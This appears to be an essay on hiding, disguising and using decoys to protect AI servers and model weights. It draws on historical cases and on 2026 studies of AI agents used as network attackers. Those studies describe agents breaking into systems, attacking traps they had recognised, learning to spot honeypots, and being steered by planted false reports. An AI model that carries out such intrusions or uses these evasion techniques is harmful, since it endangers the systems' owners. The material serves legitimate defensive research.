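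A lock's key is its secret, and its mechanism is its type. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the designer assumes that the thief knows the mechanism, which makes security a game of imperfect information. Pavlovic observes that people often hide the type as well, and that this sometimes works. A child-proof catch, for example, has no key. It protects toddlers because they cannot work out the mechanism, but it would hardly slow an adult down.

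A disguised AI server also hides its type, because a thief has to find out whether the machine is an AI server or a file server before deciding whether to attack it. This extends Pavlovic's argument, which is about how systems work and how attackers behave, to hiding one machine among many.

Copy protection on DVDs shows how such hiding can fail. Each disc has to carry the key that unlocks it to be playable. The designers hid the key and relied on most viewers not knowing where to look, but skilled attackers worked out the system. The encryption was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key within 18 seconds by trying every possibility. Pavlovic concludes that obscurity wears out and the defender has to keep renewing it.

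In Pavlovic's game, the defender gains most from learning about the attacker. The two players have borders of equal length and equal forces to spread along them, and the defender must hold enough ground to store an asset. Each player can see the other's next move only within the area that his own territory encloses or partly surrounds. A defender who pulls back into a compact circle holds the most ground for the length of his border, but he sees nothing beyond it. The attacker can then surround him, see where the defence is thinnest and push there. If the defender instead gives up a little ground, he draws the attacker forward into view. He wins in the long run if he started with enough ground and the attacker always advances into the ground he gives up. Pavlovic calls this a toy model and accepts that real attackers won't do so as reliably.

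Pavlovic also argues that the advantage shifts from attacker to defender once the attacker gets inside. A defender has to cover every way in to keep attackers out, but can catch an intruder by spotting a single giveaway. This counts against disguise, because an owner who hides a server is in the intruder's position. The owner has to suppress every signature, since a searcher needs to find only one.

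CERIAS argues that obscurity forces an attacker to probe, which gives the owner some warning. The owner gets that warning if the attacker has to visit the office or scan its network, but not if the attacker can read planning records at home. CERIAS still concludes that owners should not make secrecy their main protection.

Pavlovic argues that some obscurity survives publication, because an attacker who has read a system's code still has to invent a way to break it. Pavlovic calls this effort *logical complexity*, roughly the computation needed to construct an attack rather than to run it. For example, Pavlovic imagines a bank account that nobody could break into without producing a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. Whoever settles the conjecture can claim a $1 million prize, so a thief who took $1 million from the account would leave behind a proof worth more than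 the stolen money.

AI systems that search code for flaws now do much of this inventive work, so the need for it protects a system less than it did in 2011. But no attacker, however clever, can deduce a server's location from the code, so somebody has to find it by going to look or by asking.

### Swire's conditions

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, began working in 2001 on the question of when hiding is worthwhile, which Pavlovic's game leaves open. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) begins with two slogans that seem to contradict each other: the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships".

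Swire judges a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing the code of widely used software tells attackers little they could not find out anyway, and helps many users improve their defences. Publishing the positions of the booby traps around a military base helps the enemy without improving the base's defences. Other disclosures help both sides or neither. Publishing the address of an AI site is similar to publishing the positions of the traps, in that it helps attackers but not defenders.

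Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains why physical and computer security so often differ. It gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who gets past it will walk around it next time and may tell friends where it is. In a mailing-list reply, *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire said the idea of a "first time attack" unified the analysis. Secrecy helps most when every attack resembles a first one. How closely later attacks resemble the first depends on how many there are, what attackers learn from each, what they tell one another, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks.

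A building usually faces few attacks, because a burglar who breaks into the wrong office may go to prison. Attacks over a network take little effort, and Swire's draft put those on US military computers at more than 10,000 a month. Disguise therefore protects a server well against burglars but poorly on the internet, where strangers can send it thousands of messages and study the replies. The owner can avoid much of this probing by not connecting the server directly to the internet.

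Disguise protects a data centre less well than the small number of raids would suggest, because it also has to survive repeated searches. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected that Swire was using "attack" for two different activities. Hackers may break into somebody else's machine, but they usually study their own copy of the program first, and they can do that as often as they like. This distinction has a close physical counterpart, although Aitel, who ran a security company, thought such differences made Swire's physical analogies worthless. Raiding a data centre is dangerous and rare, but anyone can search satellite images and planning files from a desk, repeatedly and without risk.

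AI may increase the number of distinct attacks a target faces. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) notes that today's mass attacks, such as worms or networks of hijacked computers, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. Intelligent attackers could each try something different, or learn from one another's failures. Lohn finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can compensate for much of this. If the layers of defence are independent, a new layer that stops nine attempts in ten cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts. An owner can keep adding locks in this way, but a second disguise behind the first would be of no use once somebody has recognised the server.

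Swire's second variable, how much attackers learn, favours disguise most. Once one attacker has fallen into a hidden pit, the next can see the hole. Swire contrasts this with a hidden camera, which can film a hundred intruders without any of them learning that it is there. A disguised server is like the camera. A burglar who walks past it learns nothing, so the disguise works just as well the next night. With a data centre, however, observers can accumulate small pieces of information. A delivery of transformers or a job advertisement may mean little alone, but both stay on record, and later observers can add to them.

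Talk among attackers makes a larger difference after one of them finds the target than before. Suppose a server stands in one of 1,000 similar offices, and ten burglars each check one office a night. If each searches in random order without sharing notes, one of them finds the server after about 91 nights on average. If they share notes and never check the same office twice, it takes about 50. After the discovery, talk can bring in people who were not searching. A criminal who finds a valuable server has a reason to keep quiet until he has robbed it, but a journalist or hobbyist who spots a data centre would probably publish its location.

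The last variable is how easily the defender can change the defence. Swire suggests filling in old pits and digging new ones unpredictably, so that even a perfect map from the last attack is useless. If a server stays in one of the same 1,000 offices, a burglar who checks ten a week will find it in about 50 weeks on average, and in 100 at most. If the owner moves it to a random office every week, the burglar learns nothing from past searches. The chance of discovery stays at 1 percent a week, the average wait rises to 100 weeks, and the server has a 37 percent chance of still being hidden after week 100. But each move needs a van and people who know what is in it, so weekly moves would probably create more risk than they remove. Moving this often is realistic only for an encrypted file.

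Nobody has measured these variables for AI systems. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, called Swire's model "semi-mathematical" because it only ranks variables as high or low. Shostack also thought that how much attackers learn is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, such as assuming an attacker needs weeks when he needs days. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard.

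In Swire's draft, interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script that somebody else wrote, and if a step fails they don't know why. But Swire tells defenders to assume that obscurity gives no security against a determined and competent enemy. Someone who disguises a server in an office can reasonably hope to face only attackers who follow scripts, while the owner of a leading model should expect determined and competent ones too.

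### Diamonds, coins and warheads

Owners of small valuables have long used disguise. In January 1905 miners in South Africa found the Cullinan, the largest gem-quality rough diamond ever discovered, which weighed about 620 grams. Mining Weekly's *The fate of the Cullinan diamond* reports that the mining company valued it at £400,000 or more, insured it for £500,000 and posted it from Johannesburg to its London branch in an ordinary package. *How the world's largest diamond came to be part of the UK's Crown Jewels* (Guinness World Records, 2023) dates this to April. While the package was in the post, detectives on a steamboat guarded a safe that supposedly held the stone.

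Accounts of the journey disagree. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "obscurity"*, writes that the Transvaal government had already bought the diamond and that it travelled by unregistered post. The purchase came later, and Royal Collection Trust's *Diamonds in the Royal Collection* says the government gave the stone to Edward VII in 1907. Marsden, in *The Cullinan Diamond*, says the parcel was registered. If so, the senders did not rely on disguise alone, because postal staff keep a record of registered parcels and handle them more carefully. The company had also considered that the stone might be lost, since it took out insurance.

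The owners used the method again when the diamond went to Amsterdam for cutting. The Royal Navy escorted an empty box across the North Sea while a member of the Asscher family of diamond cutters carried the stone in his pocket.

Schneier, who opposed keeping the locations of network hubs secret in 2004, admires the simplicity of the Cullinan plan and collects other examples. The American Numismatic Society moved coins and currency worth hundreds of millions of dollars across Manhattan. Its director wanted it to look like "a totally ordinary office move". Staff promised to keep the date secret, and the 20 movers learned what they were carrying only that morning. In another case, a man delivering a dime worth $1.9 million flew overnight from San Jose to Newark in jeans and flip-flops, with a coach ticket to avoid attention. The airline upgraded him to first class, where he was the only passenger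 in flip-flops, but he stayed because refusing would have looked stranger.

These cases satisfy nearly all of Swire's conditions. Each was a single journey of hours or weeks, few people knew about it, and thieves could not try twice. Secrecy also stopped mattering on arrival. Police escorted the coins, for instance, to a fortress-like vault. For AI, the closest parallel is a courier carrying encrypted drives from one guarded site to another, rather than a server that stays in one place for years.

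A case from Pakistan involves a much stronger attacker. *The Ally From Hell*, a 2011 article by Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder in *The Atlantic*, reported that Pakistan was moving nuclear weapons and their parts through normal traffic in civilian-style vehicles without noticeable defences, instead of in armoured convoys. According to the article, Pakistani officials feared that the United States might try to seize or disable the arsenal, especially after American forces entered the country unopposed that May to kill Osama bin Laden. Pakistan's foreign ministry dismissed the article as fiction. Within days, the military announced that it was training 8,000 more people to protect the arsenal.

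The article relied heavily on unnamed officials, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was right, but the reasoning it attributed to Pakistan makes sense. Guards on a convoy could probably fight off a local militant group, but not American special forces, and the convoy would show those forces where to go. An unmarked van is harder for a foreign state to pick out but much easier for militants to rob, so a government that fears the foreign state more will prefer the van. The method still works after being published, because an attacker who knows that Pakistan uses vans still has to find the right one. Disguise protects an AI system in this way only if enough ordinary machines or buildings look the same.

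### Aid agencies

Aid agencies are a better test, because many have used disguise for years against people trying to kill or kidnap their staff. They traditionally painted their logos on cars and offices so that armed groups would recognise them as neutral. After bombers struck the United Nations headquarters and the Red Cross offices in Baghdad in 2003, many agencies in Iraq removed their logos, worked from unmarked houses and drove ordinary local cars. Some did the same in other dangerous countries.

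The main source of figures is the Aid Worker Security Database, run by the research group Humanitarian Outcomes. It counts killings, kidnappings and serious injuries from 1997 onwards. The yearly number of victims roughly tripled between 2003 and 2013. This is weak evidence that going unmarked did not help, because the figures cover the whole world, including agencies that kept their logos, and the number of aid workers in dangerous places also changed.

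Comparing marked and unmarked cars would not solve the problem, because agencies tend to remove their logos where the danger is greatest. Suppose unmarked cars in a violent province suffer six attacks per 1,000 journeys, and marked cars in a calm one suffer two. The unmarked cars look three times as dangerous. But if marked cars in the violent province would have suffered 12, removing the logos halved the risk. No marked cars drove there, so nobody knows what their rate would have been. There is also no record of the attacks that disguise prevented, such as when a gunman let an unmarked car pass because it looked like any other.

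Aid agencies also lose some protection when they remove their logos, because armed groups that respect aid workers can no longer recognise them and may mistake an unmarked car carrying foreigners for a military contractor's. The owner of an AI server gives up much less by disguising it, since neutrality does not protect a machine from thieves. In that respect, the agencies' experience may understate how well disguise can protect equipment. However, agencies could also change cars and routes every day, an advantage that a data centre lacks.

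### Unmarked data centres

Cloud companies often put data centres in plain buildings without a sign and decline to give the address. This is usually concealment rather than full disguise, since a large windowless building with rows of cooling units does not look much like anything else.

A late 2016 column in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics examined the practice just after Amazon's cloud business had opened sites in Canada and the UK without saying where they were. Amazon's policy was to limit knowledge of the locations to people inside the company with a legitimate business need. The columnist called this "bogus secrecy". He suspected that it was partly marketing, because a street address makes a cloud seem more physical, and he thought that anyone hostile could find the sites fairly easily. A list of Amazon's sites later became public.

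He had seen how weak such secrecy could be. A spokesman for another British data centre once begged him to remove its name from an article for security reasons. But the spokesman was happy for the article to say that the site was on a former US airbase in the east of England, near the scene of a famous UFO sighting, and that it could run on gas from farm waste, which was enough for anyone with a search engine to identify it.

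Customers and partners make the location harder to keep secret, because they have good reasons to know it and can pass it on. Some customers wanted proof that their data was in the country they had paid for. One said that SAP, a business software company, was demanding the street address of the computers before it would issue a licence. The columnist reasoned that Amazon must be giving locations to its partners because they need them.

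The columnist also argues that obscurity fails in cyberspace and so must fail in the real world, but this argument is weaker. Swire argued that the two differ because computers face easy, repeated attacks and buildings mostly do not. Keeping an address undisclosed costs almost nothing, and may well deter a protester or vandal who would not spend an afternoon looking for it, though it is unlikely to stop anyone willing to do so.

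AI has made even that modest protection harder to get. Kleyman calls the belief that data centres remain obscure one of the industry's most dangerously outdated assumptions, because news reports now discuss the locations, power use and processor counts of major campuses. Operators seem to have responded by guarding their sites more closely. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, the trade association that published Kleyman's article, 84 percent said they had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months. The most common changes were better surveillance, stricter vetting of contractors, and stronger perimeters and access controls.

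### Successes and failures that nobody hears about

The known cases are a poor guide to how often disguise works, because successes are more likely to be retold. People tell the story of the Cullinan diamond because the parcel arrived. If a postal worker had stolen it, the plan would now be a standard example of negligence. People who lost smaller stones in the post are mostly forgotten. Schneier's examples come from owners who were happy to talk once the danger had passed.

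The bias can run the other way for something that has to stay hidden. Suppose 100 AI servers are disguised and thieves find ten of them. The owners of the other 90 say nothing, because talking would end the disguise. In eight of the ten thefts, the thieves copy the weights and leave the machine running, so the owner never finds out. The other two thefts reach the news. The public then knows of only two disguised servers, both robbed, and may conclude that disguise always fails, when the true failure rate is 10 percent. The owners know of only two thefts in 100, so they underestimate the rate at 2 percent.

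## The case for combining the two with decoys

An owner who disguises a system may never learn that somebody has seen through the disguise. People who favour combining disguise with guarding therefore want the owner to build defences as if attackers already knew the system's address, while still keeping the address secret. They also want decoys, which can warn the owner that somebody is looking for the system.

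The earlier example compared two ways to protect a system worth $1 billion. Open guarding failed 5 percent of the time, and a weakly defended disguise had a 6.25 percent chance of discovery. Each left an expected loss of $50 million. An owner who combines the disguise with the stronger guarding has an expected loss of 0.0625 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or about $3 million. If the disguise fails, the expected loss rises to $50 million, compared with $800 million with weak defences.

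These figures are somewhat optimistic, because visible guards raise the chance of discovery and attackers who complete a long search tend to be capable. The combination works best with defences that outsiders can't see, such as encryption and limits on outgoing data.

### How a decoy differs from a disguise

Disguise offers little protection against an informed attacker, but a decoy can still work because the attacker has to find out which of several objects is real. The guarded safe that supposedly held the Cullinan diamond was such a decoy.

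Decoys can also raise an alarm. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a false password, so anyone who does is either an intruder or an employee who has made a mistake. Security companies call small decoys, such as false passwords and keys, *canaries*.

Decoys protect the real server much better when touching one sets off an alarm. Suppose one real server stands among nine decoys, and an intruder tries all ten in random order. Without alarms, he is certain to reach the real server eventually. If each decoy he touches gives the guards an even chance of stopping him, he reaches it only about 20 percent of the time. If the real server's defences then fail 5 percent of the time, the overall chance of a theft is about 1 percent.

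Decoys of model weights are easy to make because a properly encrypted file looks like random data. An owner can make a convincing one by filling a terabyte of disk with such data. A thief who finds 23 files of that size and can't tell them apart would need about 51 hours to copy them all at one gigabit per second, instead of a little over two hours for the real one alone. But the software that runs the model has to read the real file, so a thief who can watch the disks for a while can probably pick it out.

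### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

The US Air Force once planned to use the same ratio, one real object in 23, for nuclear missiles. According to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), the search for a new way to base missiles began in the mid-1960s, when advancing technology seemed likely to make fixed targets vulnerable eventually. The Soviet Union knew where America's concrete missile silos were, and its own missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy them.

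In 1979 President Carter chose to hide 200 new missiles, called the MX, among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada. The plan itself was public. In *MX Missile Basing* (1981), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, explained that the Soviet Union would have to target every shelter to be sure of hitting every missile. If one warhead always destroys one shelter, the numbers are:

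| Arrangement | Warheads needed to destroy all 200 missiles |
|---|---|
| 200 known silos | 200 |
| 4,600 shelters | 4,600 |
| 4,600 shelters, with a defence that shoots down the first warhead aimed at each missile | 9,200 |

Each MX missile carried ten warheads, so the Soviet Union could destroy ten warheads by using one against a known silo. It would have to use 23 to do the same against the shelters. An attack with 2,300 warheads would destroy only about half the missiles on average.

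The last row of the table shows how guarding and hiding can strengthen each other. The defensive system would have to protect only the 200 shelters that held missiles, but the Soviet Union, not knowing which those were, would have to aim a second warhead at each of the 4,600 shelters. OTA warned that the Air Force would have to hide the defensive units too, and make them indistinguishable from the missiles and decoys. The units would also have to keep working close to nuclear explosions, and the United States would have had to amend or leave a treaty that limited missile defences.

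All of this depended on making shelters with missiles indistinguishable from shelters with decoys. An MX weighed 192,000 pounds (about 87 tonnes), so a truck that had delivered one would behave differently from one that had not. The decoys had to match the missiles in weight, heat, magnetism and anything else a sensor might detect, and crews had to treat every shelter the same way. The Air Force called this "preservation of location uncertainty". OTA considered it a new technology and thought some doubt might remain even after successful tests. If spies found a way to rule out half the shelters, the Soviet Union would need only 2,300 warheads. If they located every missile, the other 4,400 shelters would offer no protection and the Soviet Union would again need only 200.

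The Carter administration estimated that the system would cost about $33 billion in 1980 dollars, but the Soviet Union could respond by building more warheads. OTA calculated that, if recent trends continued, the United States would need about 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. It would have to decide how many to build before it knew what the Soviet Union was doing. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, pointed out that the design was based on a limit on Soviet weapons from a treaty that the United States had not ratified. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union could build enough weapons to neutralise the system.

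The plan also faced strong opposition in the region. OTA thought construction might make thousands of square miles of rangeland unproductive. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, the Reagan administration took office wanting the missile but worried about the politics of the shelters, and in March 1981 it appointed a panel to review the alternatives. Reagan cancelled the shelters that October. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos, whose locations the Soviet Union already knew.

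The MX plan failed partly because the owner had to pay for every extra shelter in advance, while the attacker could wait to see what was built before responding. False AI files avoid this problem because another terabyte of random data costs very little. However, the MX only had to survive one sudden attack, in which the Soviet Union would use up a warhead on each empty shelter. A thief who opens a false file still has all his tools and can try the next one. Decoys against theft therefore need to raise an alarm as well as waste the attacker's effort.

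### Telling human attackers about decoys

The Soviet Union knew about the MX decoys and would still have had to attack them. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the largest experiment on whether decoys also work against hackers who know there may be decoys. More than 130 professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, attacked test networks, some with decoys and some without. The researchers also told some of the testers that there might be deception and told the others nothing, which made four groups.

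*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results, comparing how far the groups got. Combining decoys with a warning had the greatest effect on the attackers' behaviour, compared with a group that had neither. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) summarises the study as finding that testers who had heard about deception made less progress and put in more effort, even when they could not reliably pick out the decoys.

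This is good evidence that decoys still work against an attacker who knows they exist but not which objects they are. The warning makes such an attacker doubt the real machines as well. An owner could therefore announce that a network contains decoys, whereas announcing a disguise would make it useless. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the scheme can be public as long as the owner keeps secret which object is real. That secret is a weak key, though, because each MX missile had only 23 possible shelters, while a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities.

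The testers also faced no risk of prison, which might make real criminals even more cautious. And they had limited time, while a state can spend months working out which machines are real. Another experiment, *The Moonraker Study* (by Shade, Rogers and colleagues), found that deception on the computers themselves stopped people from completing a particular data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

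### AI agents as attackers

Many network attackers are now AI agents, language models that can use tools and carry out an attack by themselves. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposed using false credentials, misdirection and endless loops against them. Cordeiro and colleagues report that these methods protected all 11 practice machines in the test. By 2026 the approach had become popular. *Getting Agents to tell on themselves*, a 2026 blog post by Thinkst, which sells canaries (decoys that raise an alert when an intruder touches them), notes that OpenAI and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had both recommended deception that year.

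AI agents often recognise a decoy and attack it anyway. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 AI models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files, and asked which lines looked worth attacking. The models chose the traps 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for 47 human testers. Models that identified a trap in their written reasoning still attacked it 73 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, recognised 98 percent of the traps and attacked 73 percent.

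The same study suggests that decoys distract AI agents less than they distract people. Decoys cut people's chance of finding a real weakness by about 22 percent, but there was no significant reduction for the models. The models also found 77.6 percent of the real weaknesses, while humans found 44 percent. An owner should therefore expect an AI attacker to touch the decoy and then continue towards the real system.

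As hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, each model gave a single answer and had no tools or memory. The models also faced no penalty for marking a trap as worth attacking, so the rates could be different in a real attack.

Tracebit, another company that sells decoys, tested ten models in a working cloud environment. Over 951 runs, the models that gained full administrator rights took 14 minutes on average to do so. In 95.9 percent of the runs that got that far, a canary alerted the defender first, typically about eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. That is enough warning to be useful to an automated defence, but it leaves a person very little time to read the alert and decide what to do.

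#### Whether decoys prevent attacks or only detect them

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, compared three versions of the same system to separate the effect of decoys from that of ordinary security. The first leaked a real key on a debugging page. The second had no leak. The third had a false key in place of the real one and cut off anyone who used it. A small AI model with 4 billion parameters attacked each version 20 times. It stole the records in all 20 attacks on the first version and in none of the attacks on the other two. Closing the leak therefore accounted for all the prevention the test could measure. In the third version, the decoy also identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions.

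Ghifiardi also found that the position of a decoy matters. In an earlier trial with a slightly larger model, the decoys were beside the real leak. The agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. Each arrangement had only one session, but the earlier trial shows how an agent with an easy route has no reason to explore. An owner should put decoys where an attacker has to look.

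*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that combined decoys with a more elaborate defence. AI agents read the source code of web applications and planned false pages and passwords for each. A program watched every visitor. If a visitor used a decoy, or attacked a part of the application that the agents had marked as risky, the program silently sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy containing a false secret. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real break-ins. The table gives the number of tasks in which they compromised the real application.

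| Attacker | Tasks | No defence | Decoys and diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 20 | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 ARTEX tasks had no valid run with the defence in place, but the difference is still large. ARTEX often broke into the copy instead of the real system. It usually revealed itself as an attacker within about six requests, in under half a minute. In 30 of 110 valid runs, including some with a more elaborate version of the defence, it reported a planted secret as genuine. Five of those 30 reports also called something else a decoy. Opus 4.8 was harder to fool and never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, though the defence still diverted most of its attacks.

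It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the decoys. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic defence, the program identified the attacker from an attack on a risky part of the application, and in the other 23 from a decoy. Roh and colleagues also did not test blocking the attacker instead of diverting it. Ghifiardi's results suggest that blocking might have protected the real application about as well, but an attacker who receives an error message knows the attack has failed and may try again under another identity.

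#### What happens when the agent expects decoys

Most of these agents knew little about decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues gave the same agents the same evidence but told some of them how to interpret the signs that give away common honeypots. Across 1,544 attack reports, the agents without this help identified 19 percent of the honeypots, while those with it identified 97 percent. They mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7 percent of the time.

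If the intruder in the earlier example could skip 19 percent of the nine decoys without touching them, he would reach the real server about 25 percent of the time. If he could skip 97 percent, he would reach it about 94 percent of the time, and the decoys would be nearly useless. That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an agent usually has to send a honeypot some messages to recognise it, and if those messages raise an alarm, recognising the honeypot no longer helps the intruder avoid detection.

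In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested an agent against 12 real machines and eight honeypots. With a detector, the agent identified four of the honeypots from outside without mistaking any real machine for a honeypot. Once inside, it could identify all eight, although the test made this easier because only the real machines could send data out. Leaving the honeypots early cut the average cost of entering one from $0.50 to $0.04. Decoys that only waste an attacker's money are therefore weak against an agent that recognizes them and leaves early.

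A vague warning has the opposite effect. Tracebit found that warning an agent about possible deception cut the rate of full compromise from 20 percent to 3 percent, much as the warning slowed the human testers in the Tularosa study. An agent that suspects decoys but cannot identify them probably becomes wary of everything, while one that can identify them is free to attack the rest. hrbrmstr notes that the Tracebit result fits badly with the Horizon3.ai study, in which models often voiced suspicion but attacked anyway, and that nobody yet knows why the two differ.

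In Cox (2026), *Context bombs*, Tracebit's co-founder says that defenders cannot use this effect because they do not write the attacker's instructions. The company's later work suggests that defenders can get much of the benefit by other means. In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit planted a false security report that described the real targets as canaries. Across four models, runs that achieved any of the attacker's objectives fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents treated the report as true and left the real targets alone.

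When Tracebit combined nine such tricks against seven models, the models' success rate fell from 99 percent to 19 percent. Results varied widely, with OpenAI's Astra still achieving an objective in eight of its ten runs and four other models never achieving one. Tracebit says more capable models have been harder to deceive. The company sells these products. It also excluded runs in which a model refused or a provider blocked it, so its figures apply to agents that were willing to attack in one particular environment.

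### Moving the real target

Decoys become less useful as an attacker learns which ones are fake. An owner can respond by moving the real object, which engineers call *moving-target defence*. The MX plan allowed for this, since trucks could shuffle the missiles among the shelters.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Signaling Game Model for Moving Target Defense*, work out when moving is worthwhile. The owner keeps one valuable resource at one of several sites and can move it once before the attack. The attacker knows the probabilities the owner uses but not the result, and can attack only one site. If the resource is worth 1, the attacker strikes the most likely site whenever the chance of finding it there is greater than the cost of the attack. The owner's total cost is

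**chance of losing the resource + *m* × (chance of moving it)²**

where *m* is the migration cost. The formula squares the chance of moving because the demand on networks and energy often rises faster than the amount of movement.

Suppose there are three sites, an attack costs 1/3, and *m* is 1.5. If the owner never moves the resource, he loses it, at a cost of 1. If he picks each site with equal probability, an attack has a one in three chance of success, which only just covers its cost, so the model assumes that the attacker stays away. The owner's only cost is then that of moving, which is 1.5 × (2/3)², or about 0.67. Moving the resource half the time is worse, at 0.875, because it is then worthwhile to attack the original site.

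The owner can do slightly better by sometimes revealing the location. She leaves the resource in place half the time, and on half of those occasions she tells the attacker so. He then strikes and wins, which gives her an average loss of 0.25. The rest of the time she sends misleading messages that leave all three sites equally likely, and he stays away. She moves the resource less often, so migration adds only 0.375, for a total loss of 0.625. But no owner of a leading AI model would accept having it stolen a quarter of the time. The result also depends on the attacker believing the messages.

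The more useful lesson for AI is that guarding each site makes hiding among them much cheaper, because the owner needs fewer sites. To deter an attacker by uncertainty alone, the number of equally likely sites must be at least the model's value to the attacker divided by the cost of attacking one site. If breaking into a site costs 1 percent of that value, the owner needs 100 sites, but better locks that raise the cost to 10 percent reduce the number to ten.

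Migration has other drawbacks. If each site needs a server that can run the model, using three sites adds the expense of two extra servers, at about half a million dollars each, unless they can do other work in the meantime. The owner also has to erase the old copy properly after each move, or thieves will have more places to steal the weights from. And an attacker who can watch the network can find the new site by tracking the terabyte of data sent there.

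### Upkeep, false alarms and old decoys

Decoys need maintenance, and owners often neglect it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey of the internet that identified 7,605 honeypots by sending each one a single message. Owners had not updated 27 percent of them in the previous 31 months. Tracebit, in a post about its own prospects, warns that AI can quickly spot a decoy that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as a password nobody has used for six months.

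AI can also do some of the upkeep. Roh and colleagues' planning agents typically took seven to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 per application, so an owner can redesign the decoys whenever the application changes. Their system also replaced the false passwords and keys for every run. This automation does not help with physical decoys, such as a false server that needs power, network traffic and occasional visits from technicians to look real.

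A more realistic decoy can also be more dangerous. Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson (2025), in *SoK*, describe the long-standing difficulty of making a honeypot both convincing and low-risk. A convincing honeypot often runs real software, which an intruder might take over and use to attack the rest of the network. Roh and colleagues addressed this by giving their copy its own network and storage, and an owner of valuable weights would need at least that much separation.

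The owner's staff may also set off the alarm. If ten employees a year open a false file by accident and one intruder does, only one alarm in 11 is real. Somebody can still investigate all 11. Telling every employee which files are false would help prevent the accidents, but a dishonest employee would then know which files to avoid. It is safer to give the list only to the few people who handle the alarms.

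AI assistants that work for the owner make such accidents more likely. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a false one it found instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends treating the alarm as strong but inconclusive evidence and choosing a response the owner can reverse, such as the 15-minute block in the experiment. A short block is reasonable for one suspicious request for records. If somebody is copying model weights, the owner should stop the transfer until a person has checked it, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

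## Does visible guarding draw attacks?

A fence or a guard makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also suggests that the building holds something valuable. How much this matters depends on what attackers already know. Anyone can look up the address of a gigawatt campus, so a fence there reveals little. But if one small office in a row of fifty has a fence, that alone could be enough for a thief to pick it out.

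Much of the theory comes from work on how governments should protect cities and public buildings from terrorists, and the best field evidence comes from studies of car theft.

### Powell's dilemma

Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, modelled a defender who knows more than the attacker about her own weak points. As Hausken (2014) describes the model in *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, the defender divides her resources between two sites, and only she knows how vulnerable one of them is. The attacker sees how she has divided them before he chooses a target. Spending more on a weak site reduces the loss if he attacks it, but may also reveal that the site is weak and so draw an attack.

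Suppose an owner has two data centres of equal value, and an attack on either would normally succeed 30 percent of the time. She discovers a flaw that raises the figure at one of them to 60 percent. If she does nothing that outsiders can see, the attacker has no reason to prefer either site, so his average chance of success is 45 percent. A new guard would cut the chance of success by ten percentage points at whichever site she chose. But if she posts the guard at the weak site and the attacker works out why, he will attack that site and succeed 50 percent of the time, which is worse for her than the 45 percent she faced without the guard.

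Powell found that the defender generally *pools*, meaning she allocates her resources the same way whatever she knows about the weak points, so the attacker learns nothing from her spending. This holds when an extra dollar achieves no more at a weak site than at a strong one. The guard in the example meets that condition because he is worth ten points at either site.

The result may reverse if a guard reduces risk more at vulnerable sites than at stronger ones. Suppose the guard could cut the risk at the weak site by 20 points. The attacker would still strike there, but would succeed only 40 percent of the time, which is better than 45 percent.

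Many faults in an AI installation are probably of this second kind. An owner who finds unencrypted drives can remove most of the risk cheaply, without anyone outside noticing. A building too close to a public road is harder to fix, because concrete barriers would only partly solve the problem and would show everyone where the weakness was.

Powell's defender hides a weakness and the owner of a disguised AI system mainly wants to hide its value, but the same reasoning applies because heavy spending can reveal either. To make her sites look alike, the owner can guard every ordinary site as heavily as the valuable one, much as the MX crews had to treat every shelter alike. At $350,000 a year for a guard post, this would cost $17.5 million a year across 50 offices. Or she can remove the visible guards from the valuable site, which costs nothing and is simply disguise.

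### Truth, silence and bluff

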